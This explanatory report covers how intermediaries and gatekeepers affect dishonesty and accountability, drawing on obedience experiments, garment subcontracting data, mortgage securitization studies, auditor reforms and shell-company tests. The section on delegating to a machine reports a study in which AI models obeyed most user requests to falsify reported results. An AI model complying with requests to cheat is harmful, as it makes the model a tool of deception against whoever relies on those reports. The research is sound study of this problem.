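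Intermediaries may also behave worse than they would alone. The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told participants to give another person a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. In a standard version, 65 percent of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When participants did another part of the task and someone else gave the shocks, 92.5 percent stayed to the end, according to Macmillan's *Table 9.3 Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*.

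Kilham and Mann (1974) separated the roles further in an Australian experiment by having some participants relay the order to give a shock and others carry it out. Those who relayed it obeyed more often. According to *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999), 28 percent of the 25 men and 25 women who carried it out went to the maximum shock. This was the lowest rate Blass found for a standard version of Milgram's experiment. It was also the only one of ten comparisons in which men obeyed more than women, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

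In an unpublished experiment, Shelton (1982) had 24 participants read a detailed account of Milgram's work and then supervise someone giving shocks in a similar session. They knew the person receiving the shocks was acting, but not that the person giving them was acting too. When the person giving the shocks became anxious, came close to tears and begged to stop, 22 of the 24 supervisors still ordered the shocks to continue up to 450 volts, without recognizing their own part in the kind of obedience they had read about.

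Researchers disagree about what Milgram's participants believed. The experimenter had assured them that the shocks were painful but not dangerous, and some critics think the participants trusted him. Hamilton, whom Blass quotes, replies that they gave the shocks anyway. She compares them to employees who make unsafe products and believe the company couldn't be endangering its customers. A sewing supervisor who tells workers to return to a cracked building because the owner says it is safe would be in a similar position.

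Intermediaries can also affect the people on either side of them. In *Intermediaries in Corruption* (2014), Drugov, Hamman and Serra ran a bribery game between citizens and officials and found that adding an intermediary increased corruption. They concluded that the intermediary reduced both sides' moral reluctance to take part in bribery. This may be one reason people pay someone else to deliver a bribe they could easily hand over themselves.

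None of these experiments had a long chain. In Zurich, the second player could not pass the decision to a third. If each link removed 69 percent of the remaining punishment, a first player three links away would face only 3 percent of the original amount, but that calculation goes far beyond the evidence. People might treat a long chain as an obvious trick, though one version of the Zurich experiment gives limited evidence against this. In that version, the first player could be unfair only by delegating, which should have made the motive easier to suspect. Recipients took 1.53 points from first players who delegated and got an unfair result, not significantly more than the 1.31 in the main version.

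### Delegating to a machine

Software can also be an intermediary, and users can choose how precisely to instruct it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed Americans ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

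Of the people who reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. When they had to write an explicit rule, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", about 75 percent asked for honest reports. When they chose examples for the program to learn from, about half did. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. This experiment had 597 participants. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were nearly the same.

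The dial may exaggerate the effect because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People choosing at random would have appeared honest 14 percent of the time with the dial and 33 percent of the time with the three sets of examples. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the reported rolls rather than these categories, and when they relabelled the dial. Confusion is even less likely to explain the false rules, since people had to write down each lie.

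In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked the AI to cheat more than the human. Across this task and a similar one about paying tax, humans obeyed about 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing, while the AI models obeyed about 60 to 95 percent.

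These models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't describe current systems. Cheating fell most when the user's instructions ended with an explicit ban on false reports, and less with general reminders about honesty. Any person in a chain might refuse a dishonest request, and replacing people with obedient software removes that safeguard.

Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports. As in the experiments by Hamman and colleagues, people favoured agents that would behave badly on their behalf. They were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

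Delegating to software can also make people less selfish, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The results may differ because a lie in the die experiment cost only the experimenters money, whereas a selfish agent in the group game also puts its own user's money at risk.

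People may find it harder to shift blame to an AI than to another person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people recruited online to imagine a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications. In some versions the team had discriminated against applicants, and in the mildest it had put the wrong file numbers on their forms. Participants weren't told which member was at fault, and divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. They assigned the human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a colleague, even when they imagined themselves as the human.

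Participants also rated the AI as less autonomous, and in the study that measured this, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. This fits the Zurich result that delegating to a die shifted less blame than delegating to a person. But Nyilasy and colleagues did not vary how autonomous the AI seemed, and they asked about autonomy after participants had assigned responsibility, so the first answer may have influenced the second. They also did not register their plans in advance, and participants had no money at stake.

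Their scale also left out the bank that set up the team and the company that supplied the AI. Participants could shift responsibility from the AI only to the employee working beside it, who may have had little say in whether the bank used it.

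## Statistical studies of what buyers and investors could have known

Brands said after each factory disaster that they had not known where their clothes were sewn, and investors complained after 2008 that their loans were worse than sellers had described. Researchers have examined records of thousands of clothing orders and millions of home loans to find out how much the brands and investors could have known. In the garment records, the missing information was available to anyone who asked. The mortgage evidence is more mixed, and economists still disagree about part of it.

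### An order book that recorded the detours

Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2021), in *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, studied 32,477 orders that 226 factories, most of them in China, delivered to 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014. The records came from a middleman in Asia that finds factories for buyers and supervises production. They cover one of its business lines, which mostly supplied mass-market clothing to lesser-known North American brands.

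The middleman kept a list of authorized factories, all of which had passed a building inspection. Suppliers could pass orders on to other factories but were expected to report this, and in practice they reported only factories on the list. The middleman's employees also checked every order during production to make sure the clothes met the buyer's specifications. If a supplier had sent the work elsewhere, it told the employee where, and the employee checked it there.

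The middleman's staff had therefore been visiting unauthorized factories as part of their normal work, but the business line began recording this only after Rana Plaza collapsed. The new records showed that 36 percent of orders, or nearly 12,000 in eight months, had gone to factories not on the list. The middleman did not tell suppliers about the records or penalize anyone, so suppliers had no new reason to lie.

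Information about safety and about where the work was done had been going to different people. Building inspectors knew what a safe factory looked like, but they visited only occasionally, perhaps once a year. It was the employees sent to check the clothes who saw where the work was really done.

Most factories either never subcontracted without authorization or always did. The last column of this table is calculated from Caro and colleagues' figures.

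| Unauthorized subcontracting | Factories | Share of all orders | Share of unauthorized orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 128 | 36% | 0% |
| Sometimes | 72 | 58% | 82% |
| Always | 26 | 6% | 18% |

The worst offenders, which industry insiders call "mock factories", have passed the buyers' audits but make nothing themselves. *Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) advises brands to drop these suppliers first. This is easy once someone has looked at the records, but it would remove less than a fifth of unauthorized subcontracting, because most unauthorized orders came from factories that made some of their orders themselves and subcontracted others.

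About half of the orders placed in Vietnam, Cambodia and China went to unauthorized factories, compared with 0.15 percent in Bangladesh, or about 6 orders out of 4,000. Bangladeshi suppliers were under intense scrutiny in the months after Rana Plaza, and may have stopped using unauthorized workshops or stopped telling the middleman about them.

### Which orders went elsewhere

The best predictor of whether a factory would pass an order to an unauthorized factory was whether it had done so with the previous order. If it had, it was 31 percentage points more likely to do so again. Caro and colleagues think the main reason is overflow. A factory that has room for ten orders and accepts fourteen will probably pass on several in a row. But a factory might also pass on a batch of similar orders together, such as the same shirt in four colours, and the data can't separate these explanations. A preliminary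 analysis found that the effect was stronger when factories were busier, which supports the overflow explanation.

When a buyer paid 25 percent less than the factory's usual price for that type of product, the chance of unauthorized subcontracting rose by about 3 percentage points, less than critics of the industry might expect. This result doesn't contradict Plambeck and Taylor's theory that lower margins can make suppliers more careful, because these suppliers faced no penalty and had no reason to hide anything.

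Caro and colleagues report that 24 percent of rush orders went to unauthorized factories, compared with 38 percent of orders with more than two months to complete. They suggest that buyers order basic clothes, such as plain pullovers, far in advance, and that these are simple enough for a small workshop to make. Fashion items have shorter deadlines but need more skill.

Only 6 percent of well-known brands' orders went to unauthorized factories, compared with 37 percent of other buyers' orders. The gap shrinks to about 8 percentage points after accounting for which factory received the order and for other differences, so much of the raw difference seems to come from which factories these brands used. The estimate comes from only about 700 orders, but it fits the theory that a company learns more about its suppliers when it has more to lose from a scandal.

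These results come from ordinary business records, not an experiment. For example, a buyer might offer a low price because it already suspects the supplier will use a cheaper workshop. Caro and colleagues used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but they can't rule it out.

### Forecasting where an order will go

To test whether a buyer could have foreseen this, Caro and colleagues fitted simple models to the earlier orders and used them to predict the later ones. They repeated the test four times, with between 20 and 80 percent of the orders in the earlier group.

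| What the forecast uses | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (assumes every order stays at an authorized factory) | 48–62% |
| Details of the order, such as its price, size and deadline | 51–67% |
| Details of the order and the factory's past record | 82–85% |
| Details of the order and what happened to the factory's previous order | 92–94% |

In one of these tests, the model using each factory's past record was right 85 percent of the time. Out of every 1,000 later orders, 394 went to unauthorized factories. The model would have flagged about 376 orders, of which about 310 had gone to unauthorized factories. A buyer who investigated only the flagged orders would have found almost four-fifths of the unauthorized ones, while investigating about 66 orders that had not gone to unauthorized factories.

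But the details of the order alone improved the forecast by only one to five percentage points over assuming that every order stayed at an authorized factory. The forecast worked because it used the factory's past record, which did not exist until someone started writing down what suppliers said. A brand that had never asked could not have made this forecast, but it could have asked, and the middleman's employees already knew the answer.

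Predicting the behaviour of a new supplier is harder. A separate model that used only a factory's visible characteristics was right for 63 to 80 percent of suppliers. Assuming that no factory in this sample subcontracted without authorization would have been right for 57 percent of them. One warning sign was product range, since factories that made more than four types of clothing used unauthorized factories more than average.

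All the data come from one middleman, and Caro and colleagues decline to generalize about the industry. They don't know which factories received the diverted orders or how safe those factories were. Some unlisted factories in China were safer than the average workshop in Bangladesh but lacked the resources to complete the paperwork. The model can therefore predict that an order will go to a factory the buyer doesn't know about, but not that anyone will be hurt there.

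A larger problem is that suppliers may have been honest only because they weren't penalized for it. If the middleman used the records to cancel contracts, suppliers might start lying to the middleman's employees, much as the theory of audits predicts. Caro and colleagues suggest making certification easier, so that suppliers have more authorized factories to choose from, and helping suppliers plan their workload. They leave open how a buyer can get truthful answers while dropping the factories with the worst answers.

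### Lending on either side of 620

Researchers have asked whether mortgage lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. Simply comparing sold and unsold loans can't answer this question, because lenders that sell most of their loans may differ from other lenders in many other ways. The best-known attempt to answer it uses a quirk in credit scores.

American lenders rate borrowers with a FICO score, which is based on their history of borrowing and repaying, not on their income or assets. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac warned about borrowers who scored below 620. Borrowers who score 621 are hardly better risks than those who score 619, so if their loans turn out very differently, the likely reason is that the market treated them differently.

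Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, argued that private investors used a credit score of 620 as a rule of thumb, which made loans just above it easier to sell. They examined more than a million securitized subprime loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, more than twice as many were just above 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often within two years. The gap was 10 to 25 percent of the average default rate of 5 percent, or roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

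They concluded that lenders had been less careful with loans they expected to sell. Checking whether a borrower's job is secure takes effort, and a lender has little reason to do it if the buyer will see only a spreadsheet of loan data.

For loans with full documentation, the cutoff was 600. Again, about twice as many loans just above it as just below it went into securities, but the two groups showed no significant difference in defaults. Keys and colleagues inferred that selling loans does less damage when the paperwork already contains most of what a lender needs to know.

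If Keys and colleagues are right, the cutoff rule that investors used helped to make the investors' own information worse. In an earlier draft, they noted that the credit score predicted defaults less well around the cutoff because lenders had changed their behaviour there. An investor who relied on past data would have expected a loan with a score of 621 to be at least as safe as one with a score of 619.

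### Whose rule was it?

Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, objected that lenders themselves used the 620 cutoff to screen applicants. In 1995, Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review of borrowers who scored above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed" one below 620, though it did not refuse to buy loans below 620. Fannie Mae gave similar instructions, and both companies built the cutoffs into software that most lenders used. An applicant with a score of 619 was therefore more likely to be referred to a human reviewer than one with 620, whether or not the lender planned to sell the loan.

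Bubb and Kaufman also showed why a lender that never sells a loan might review only applicants below a cutoff. Suppose a detailed review costs a share *c* of the loan and catches a share *s* of the applicants who would default. If an applicant repays with probability *x*, and defaulters repay nothing, the review saves an average of (1 − *x*)*s* per dollar lent. The lender gains only if this exceeds *c*, so it reviews applicants whose chance of repaying is below 1 − *c*/*s*.

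For example, if a review costs 0.5 percent of the loan and catches one future defaulter in ten, the cutoff is a 95 percent chance of repaying. About 5 percent of loans just above the cutoff default, because nobody there gets a detailed review, compared with about 4.5 percent just below it, where the review removes some bad applicants. Loans just above the cutoff therefore default about 11 percent more often, which resembles the pattern Keys and colleagues found, even though this lender keeps every loan.

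To separate the two explanations, Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans the lenders had kept, and looked at the share of loans sold rather than the number. If lenders make 1,000 loans at a credit score of 619 and 2,000 at 620 and sell 90 percent of each, the number sold doubles, but a lender's chance of keeping any particular loan is 10 percent at both scores. Only a change in that chance would affect how much a lender stands to lose by being careless.

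In the main group of loans from 2003 to 2007, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from a base of about 23 percent, while the share of loans sold fell by 0.6 points. The default rate is much higher than in the earlier study partly because Bubb and Kaufman followed the loans for three years. They also found that the cutoff persisted in 2008 and 2009, when private investors had almost stopped buying mortgages.

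They then applied their opponents' method to loans that lenders had kept. At a credit score of 620, the number of these loans jumped by about 40 percent and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. By the same reasoning, this would show that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, because private investors used the 620 rule but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18 percent of the loans in their main group had belonged to both kinds of owner at different times, so the markets could not have been separate.

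The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret the effects of state laws. Georgia and New Jersey briefly had strict rules against abusive lending between 2002 and 2004, and Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank while the rules were in force. They took this as evidence that the jump depended on how easily lenders could sell loans. But the rules also restricted lending directly, and Bubb and Kaufman found that the share of loans sold in the two states did not fall relative to neighbouring states.

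Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, defended the original finding with data on both sold and bank-held loans. They reported that both the share of low-documentation subprime loans that lenders sold and the time it took to sell them affected how lenders screened those loans. Bubb and Kaufman had found almost no difference in selling time in their main group. For very large loans, the difference was about three weeks, which they considered too short to matter. In the published version of their paper, they still maintained that the cutoff provides no evidence on whether selling loans makes lenders careless.

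The objection is strong enough that the 10 to 25 percent figure should not be used to measure the damage done by securitization. The instructions to lenders are documented, and the idea that private investors invented the cutoff does not explain why it survived after they left. Loan sales may still have done harm, but the 620 cutoff is a poor place to look for it.

*Does Securitization Weaken Screening Incentives?* (Choi and Kim, 2020) examined how long lenders spent on mortgage applications. At the end of 2007, loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy became much harder to sell, while smaller ones did not. Lenders then began to spend significantly more time on applications for the larger loans than for the smaller ones, and the gap widened more at banks that had relied heavily on selling their loans. This supports the suspicion that lenders are less careful when they can sell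 their loans, though they may also have worried more about large loans for other reasons as house prices fell.

### What buyers could see before the sale

Investors could also learn about a loan after the lender had made it. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Securitization and Loan Performance*, studied 721,767 loans that one large American mortgage bank made between January 2004 and February 2008, 89 percent of which it sold. They found that the bank checked borrowers less carefully when it expected to be able to sell the loan, but that the loans it sold performed better than those it kept.

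Both findings can be true at once. In a hypothetical example, a bank makes 100 easy-to-sell loans, 30 of them bad, and 100 hard-to-sell loans, 20 of them bad. A few months later, some borrowers with bad loans have already missed a payment. Investors then buy 90 of the easy-to-sell loans, including 22 bad ones, and 60 of the hard-to-sell loans, including 6 bad ones. About 19 percent of the loans they buy are bad, compared with 44 percent of those the bank keeps.

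The delay between making and selling a loan gave investors this advantage. They could see whether the borrower was paying, how similar loans were performing and how local house prices were changing. Besides the usual small random sample, some private investors asked to see the worst loans. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in performance to information that arrived during the delay.

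They also distinguished carelessness that buyers could have seen from carelessness they could not. Borrowers who scored just above 660 fell behind on payments more often than those just below, but the gap disappeared after accounting for everything the bank had recorded about them. An investor with those records could have noticed that the bank was relaxing its standards. The gap at 620 remained, so it must have come from something the bank had not recorded. This part of the study uses the same kind of cutoff that Bubb and Kaufman criticize, but the comparison between sold and unsold loans does not.

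The bank was not typical. It relied heavily on outside brokers and low-documentation loans, and by early 2009, 28 percent of its loans were at least 60 days behind on payments. Still, the results contradict the idea that investors bought whatever loans the bank wanted to get rid of.

Investors could have seen some of the risk without any investigation. *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (2017), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, suggests that the problem may have been the making and selling of observably riskier loans rather than securitization itself. Low-documentation loans did especially badly in the crisis. The loan data showed which borrowers had not been asked to prove their income, though investors might not have known which of them had exaggerated it.

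### False data and mistaken forecasts

Investors could use such data only if the entries were true. Herndon, an economist at Loyola Marymount University, writes that all the major intermediaries systematically misrepresented what they were selling to investors. He cites studies by Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) and by Griffin and Maturana (2016), among others. To detect a false income or a missing second mortgage, someone has to compare the spreadsheet with another source, such as the borrower's tax return or the county's property register. The banks that packaged the loans were better placed to do this than investors, since they had access to the loan files.

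*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) puts more weight on honest error, and argues that industry insiders misjudged house prices rather than cheated. Jiang and colleagues point out that the lenders accused of unloading bad loans on investors also suffered the heaviest losses of any financial institutions, which is hard to explain if they expected those losses.

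The interest rates lenders charged support the same conclusion. Bubb and Kaufman found that borrowers with a credit score of 620 paid rates only about 0.06 percentage points higher than those just below, although their default rate within three years was 3.3 percentage points higher. On a $200,000 loan, the extra interest is about $126 a year, or $378 over three years. That covers the extra defaults only if each one costs the lender less than about $11,500. A lender might have expected losses that small if it thought house prices would keep rising, because it could then sell the house for nearly as much as the borrower owed. After prices fell, a foreclosure could cost far more.

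Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2009), cited by Bubb and Kaufman, found that lenders were charging somewhat more for loans that were large compared with the value of the house well before the crisis. This suggests that the companies influencing those rates expected more defaults, even if they underestimated how many.

Dishonesty and mistaken optimism can also reinforce each other. A bank that expects house prices to rise may not care whether a borrower's income is real, because it expects to recover its money from the house either way. Investors could have insisted on checks of more loan files, which would have exposed false incomes and careless lending, but they could not have used those checks to predict when house prices would fall.

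## Field tests of auditors, identity checks and ownership registers

Checking more loan files would have helped investors only if the people checking them reported honestly. Auditors had certified the Ali Enterprises factory shortly before it burned, and bankers at Danske's Estonian branch were secretly selling companies whose owners they were supposed to identify. Researchers have tested what makes people in these roles honest, either by changing the rules for some of them or by posing as their customers.

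### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, and can hire a different one next time. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

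The regulator could revoke dishonest auditors' licences, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

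Together with the regulator, Duflo and her team ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. The others could no longer choose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within two weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

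Late in the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, including 73 percent with readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found that 59 percent were over the limit. A reading just under the limit is easy to invent and probably looks less suspicious than a very low one.

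The same pattern appeared across all the pollutants. This table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| | According to the auditors | According to the colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 85% | 56% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 67% | 62% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. The drop did not come from attracting more honest firms, since the 15 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year reported more pollution at the plants where the central pool paid them.

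About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that difference is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. However, the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants.

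Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity or water in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over. An honest report therefore carried a high risk of these penalties for the worst polluters and little risk for plants slightly over the limit.

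The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on the reports. Part of the drop in pollution comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment also can't show which change mattered most, because the reformed plants got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But Duflo and her colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

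The reform in Gujarat did more than lead plants to hide their pollution, although in theory more auditing can lead suppliers to hide problems instead of fixing them. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have cleaned up for the day, but pollution was still lower months after the last visit.

### Workers who inspect their own factory

An auditor sees a factory for a few days a year, while its workers are there every day. Workers at Rana Plaza noticed cracks in the building a day before it collapsed. Three months later, Bangladesh changed its labour law to require a safety committee, with equal numbers of workers and managers, in every factory with 50 or more workers. Each committee must assess the factory's risks every three months, investigate accidents and recommend improvements. Factory owners resisted the committees, which they saw as a step toward collective bargaining,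 and the government did little to enforce the law.

The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 clothing companies and retailers that included Walmart and Gap, decided to enforce the law on its members' suppliers. If a factory refused to cooperate, the Alliance could suspend it from all members' supply chains. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years.

Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, tested the programme in 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. She randomly chose 41 factories to start at once, while the others waited. The Alliance trained four members of each committee for two days, approved an action plan and then monitored the committee for six months by email, phone and visits. The Alliance helped fund the research but had no right to review the paper before its release.

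A few months into the programme, 56 percent of its committees had assessed their factory's risks, compared with 15 percent in factories still waiting to join. Assessors who walked the production floor also found slightly safer conditions. For instance, workers were more likely to wear protective equipment and use machines with proper guards. Boudreau found no sign that factories cut wages or jobs in response, or that workers became less productive.

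In the 62 factories with usable records, about 15 percent fewer workers visited the medical clinic each day, though the evidence for this drop is weaker. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, if at all, apparently because workers reported more minor ones. A brand that judged its suppliers by their injury registers could therefore have concluded that the committees made factories more dangerous.

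The gains came from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Several months after the intensive monitoring ended, the committees still followed the law more closely than those in the waiting factories, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

The committees also had no measurable effect on building repairs, which often required large investments. Nobody died at work in these factories during the study, so the study can't show whether committees prevent disasters. A committee that can only recommend improvements might not have helped at Rana Plaza, where the managers already knew about the cracks.

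Boudreau's visits exposed a weakness in the Alliance's monitoring. At 13 of 36 factories in the programme, the committee had not yet assessed any risks, but the Alliance had recorded the assessment as done at all 13. A couple of factories had falsified the document, and at a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. Factories sent most of their evidence by email, and a form filled in by a manager can look just like one filled in by a committee.

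### Researchers who posed as customers

*Global Shell Games* describes an experiment that tested whether formation agents, who set up companies for customers, find out who those customers are, as international rules require. The researchers invented 21 business consultants from different countries and emailed agents in their names to ask for companies.

In their emails, the researchers gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as limiting legal liability, paying less tax and keeping business private. They asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. They counted an agent as fully compliant if it required a certified copy of a passport or similar document, and as partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy. An agent that offered a company without requiring any identification was non-compliant, because the police could hardly trace the company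 to its owner.

Researchers sent about 7,100 emails to 3,773 agents in 2010 and 2011, and about 5,400 in a second round in 2020 and 2021. The table shows the results from *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022). The published percentages don't add up to exactly 100.

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
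| Offer, certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer, uncertified copy accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer, no identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The two samples differ, so the small rise from 8.7 to 10 percent doesn't prove that agents became more careless. The researchers searched more thoroughly for agents the second time and may have found more firms that never deal with foreigners. Some agents had also closed in the meantime, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers. But if a decade of new rules had made untraceable companies much harder to get, the second round should have shown some improvement.

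Rich countries did worse than the offshore centres they often criticize. In the first round, a customer had to email more than 25 agents in offshore centres, on average, to get one offer of a company without identification. The average was about 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States did especially badly. Most American agents never replied, perhaps because they serve only local customers, but 274 of the 336 American replies that offered a company required no identification.

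Pressure from rich countries may explain why offshore centres did better. Findley and colleagues compared the first round's results with an index of the laws in 61 countries and territories. Places with stricter laws tended to have stricter agents, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the differences in agents' behaviour. Agents in Britain were laxer than its laws would suggest, and laxer than agents in leading offshore centres among its overseas territories.

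Formation agents make weak gatekeepers because a determined customer can soon find one that offers an untraceable company, even in the stricter places. If each agent independently has a 10 percent chance of making such an offer, a customer who emails 25 agents has a 93 percent chance of receiving at least one. At the offshore rate of about 4 percent, 25 emails give a 64 percent chance and 75 emails give a 95 percent chance.

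The researchers also varied how suspicious the customers looked. The rules tell agents to check risky customers more closely, so an honest-looking consultant from a low-risk country should have faced fewer checks than someone who fitted the profile of a money launderer. In both rounds, agents treated them nearly alike. Treating customers alike does no harm if an agent demands a certified passport from all of them, but many agents did not ask for any identification.

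Banks behaved similarly. In a companion experiment, described in the draft *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up twelve real companies and used them to ask 12,000 banks and other financial firms for accounts. Neither the country where a company was registered nor the wording of its email made much difference to whether banks offered an account. A company with a turnover of $30 million also did no better than one with $500,000. The draft attributes these results to large organisations making employees follow standard procedures, which leave little room for judging individual customers.

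These experiments ended at the email stage, so some agents might still have asked for a passport before registering the company, and some that never replied may have been rejecting a suspicious customer. But because the agents didn't know anyone was observing them, the results are more informative than a survey in which they describe their own habits.

### Registers of the real owners

If many agents and banks won't identify a company's owner, the state can require the company to do it. An ordinary company register may list only nominees and other companies. A beneficial ownership register also names the real owners, defined in most countries as anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. With such a register, the detective who had to write to Belize for a formation agent's name could find the real owner in a few minutes.

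An ownership register works only if its entries are true, and the person with the best reason to lie supplies them. Britain opened a public register of owners in 2016 without checking what companies entered. Findley and colleagues mention one owner called Mr Jesus Christ, whose country of residence is "Heaven", and another called Mr XXXXXX. Such entries are easy to spot, but an entry looks normal when a launderer uses the name of a real stranger.

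A register can check whether a listed person exists and has agreed to the entry and, separately, whether that person controls the company. Since 18 November 2025, Britain has required new company directors to prove their identity, either to the government or through an authorized agent. Existing directors had to do so at their next annual filing, and the rule also covers people listed as owners. This should remove false entries such as Mr Christ and make it harder to misuse a stranger's name, as may have happened to the Belgian dentist Ali Moulaye.

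It would not have exposed the people behind SP Trading. Its director, Lu Zhang, was a real person who could have shown a real passport. To discover that she was only a nominee, someone would have had to ask who gave her instructions and who paid for the plane. Britain also relies partly on formation agents to verify their own customers, so the customer chooses and pays the checker, as in Gujarat before the reform. British agents did poorly in the first Global Shell Games round.

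Journalists and campaigners can help verify an ownership register if it is public. Howard Wilkinson began to uncover the Danske scandal by comparing a company's public accounts with what he could see at the bank. A 2018 European Union directive gave everyone access to member states' ownership registers, but in November 2022 the EU's highest court struck that part down, ruling that it interfered too seriously with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then closed their registers to the public. Police kept their access, and under newer EU rules, journalists and campaigners can get access if they show a legitimate interest.

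The economists and political scientists Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi have studied whether requiring companies to disclose their owners changes property purchases. From 2016 the US Treasury made title insurers in certain areas report who owned the companies that paid cash for expensive homes. The researchers found little sign that this discouraged such purchases. In 2022 Britain began requiring foreign companies that own property there to name their owners in a public register, and companies based in tax havens then bought less property there.

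The British rule was stricter because a regulated professional had to verify the information, and a company that did not register could not freely sell its property. But Russia invaded Ukraine the same year, and new sanctions may also have deterred some buyers. The contrast between the two countries fits the idea that verification matters, but doesn't prove it.

### How the United States built a register and gave it up

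Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021, partly because criminals could so easily form anonymous American companies. It required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. The database was open to law enforcement but not to the public. Companies began filing in January 2024, although court orders suspended the requirement for part of the winter of 2024–25.

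Many businesses and states opposed the law. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* announces that 26 states were supporting a legal challenge and argues that the law intruded on matters states traditionally control. It cites FinCEN's estimate that 32.6 million businesses would spend more than 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion on compliance in the first two years. That averages about four and a half hours and $900 per business, which is a small burden for each, but the total is large for a law aimed at a small minority of them.

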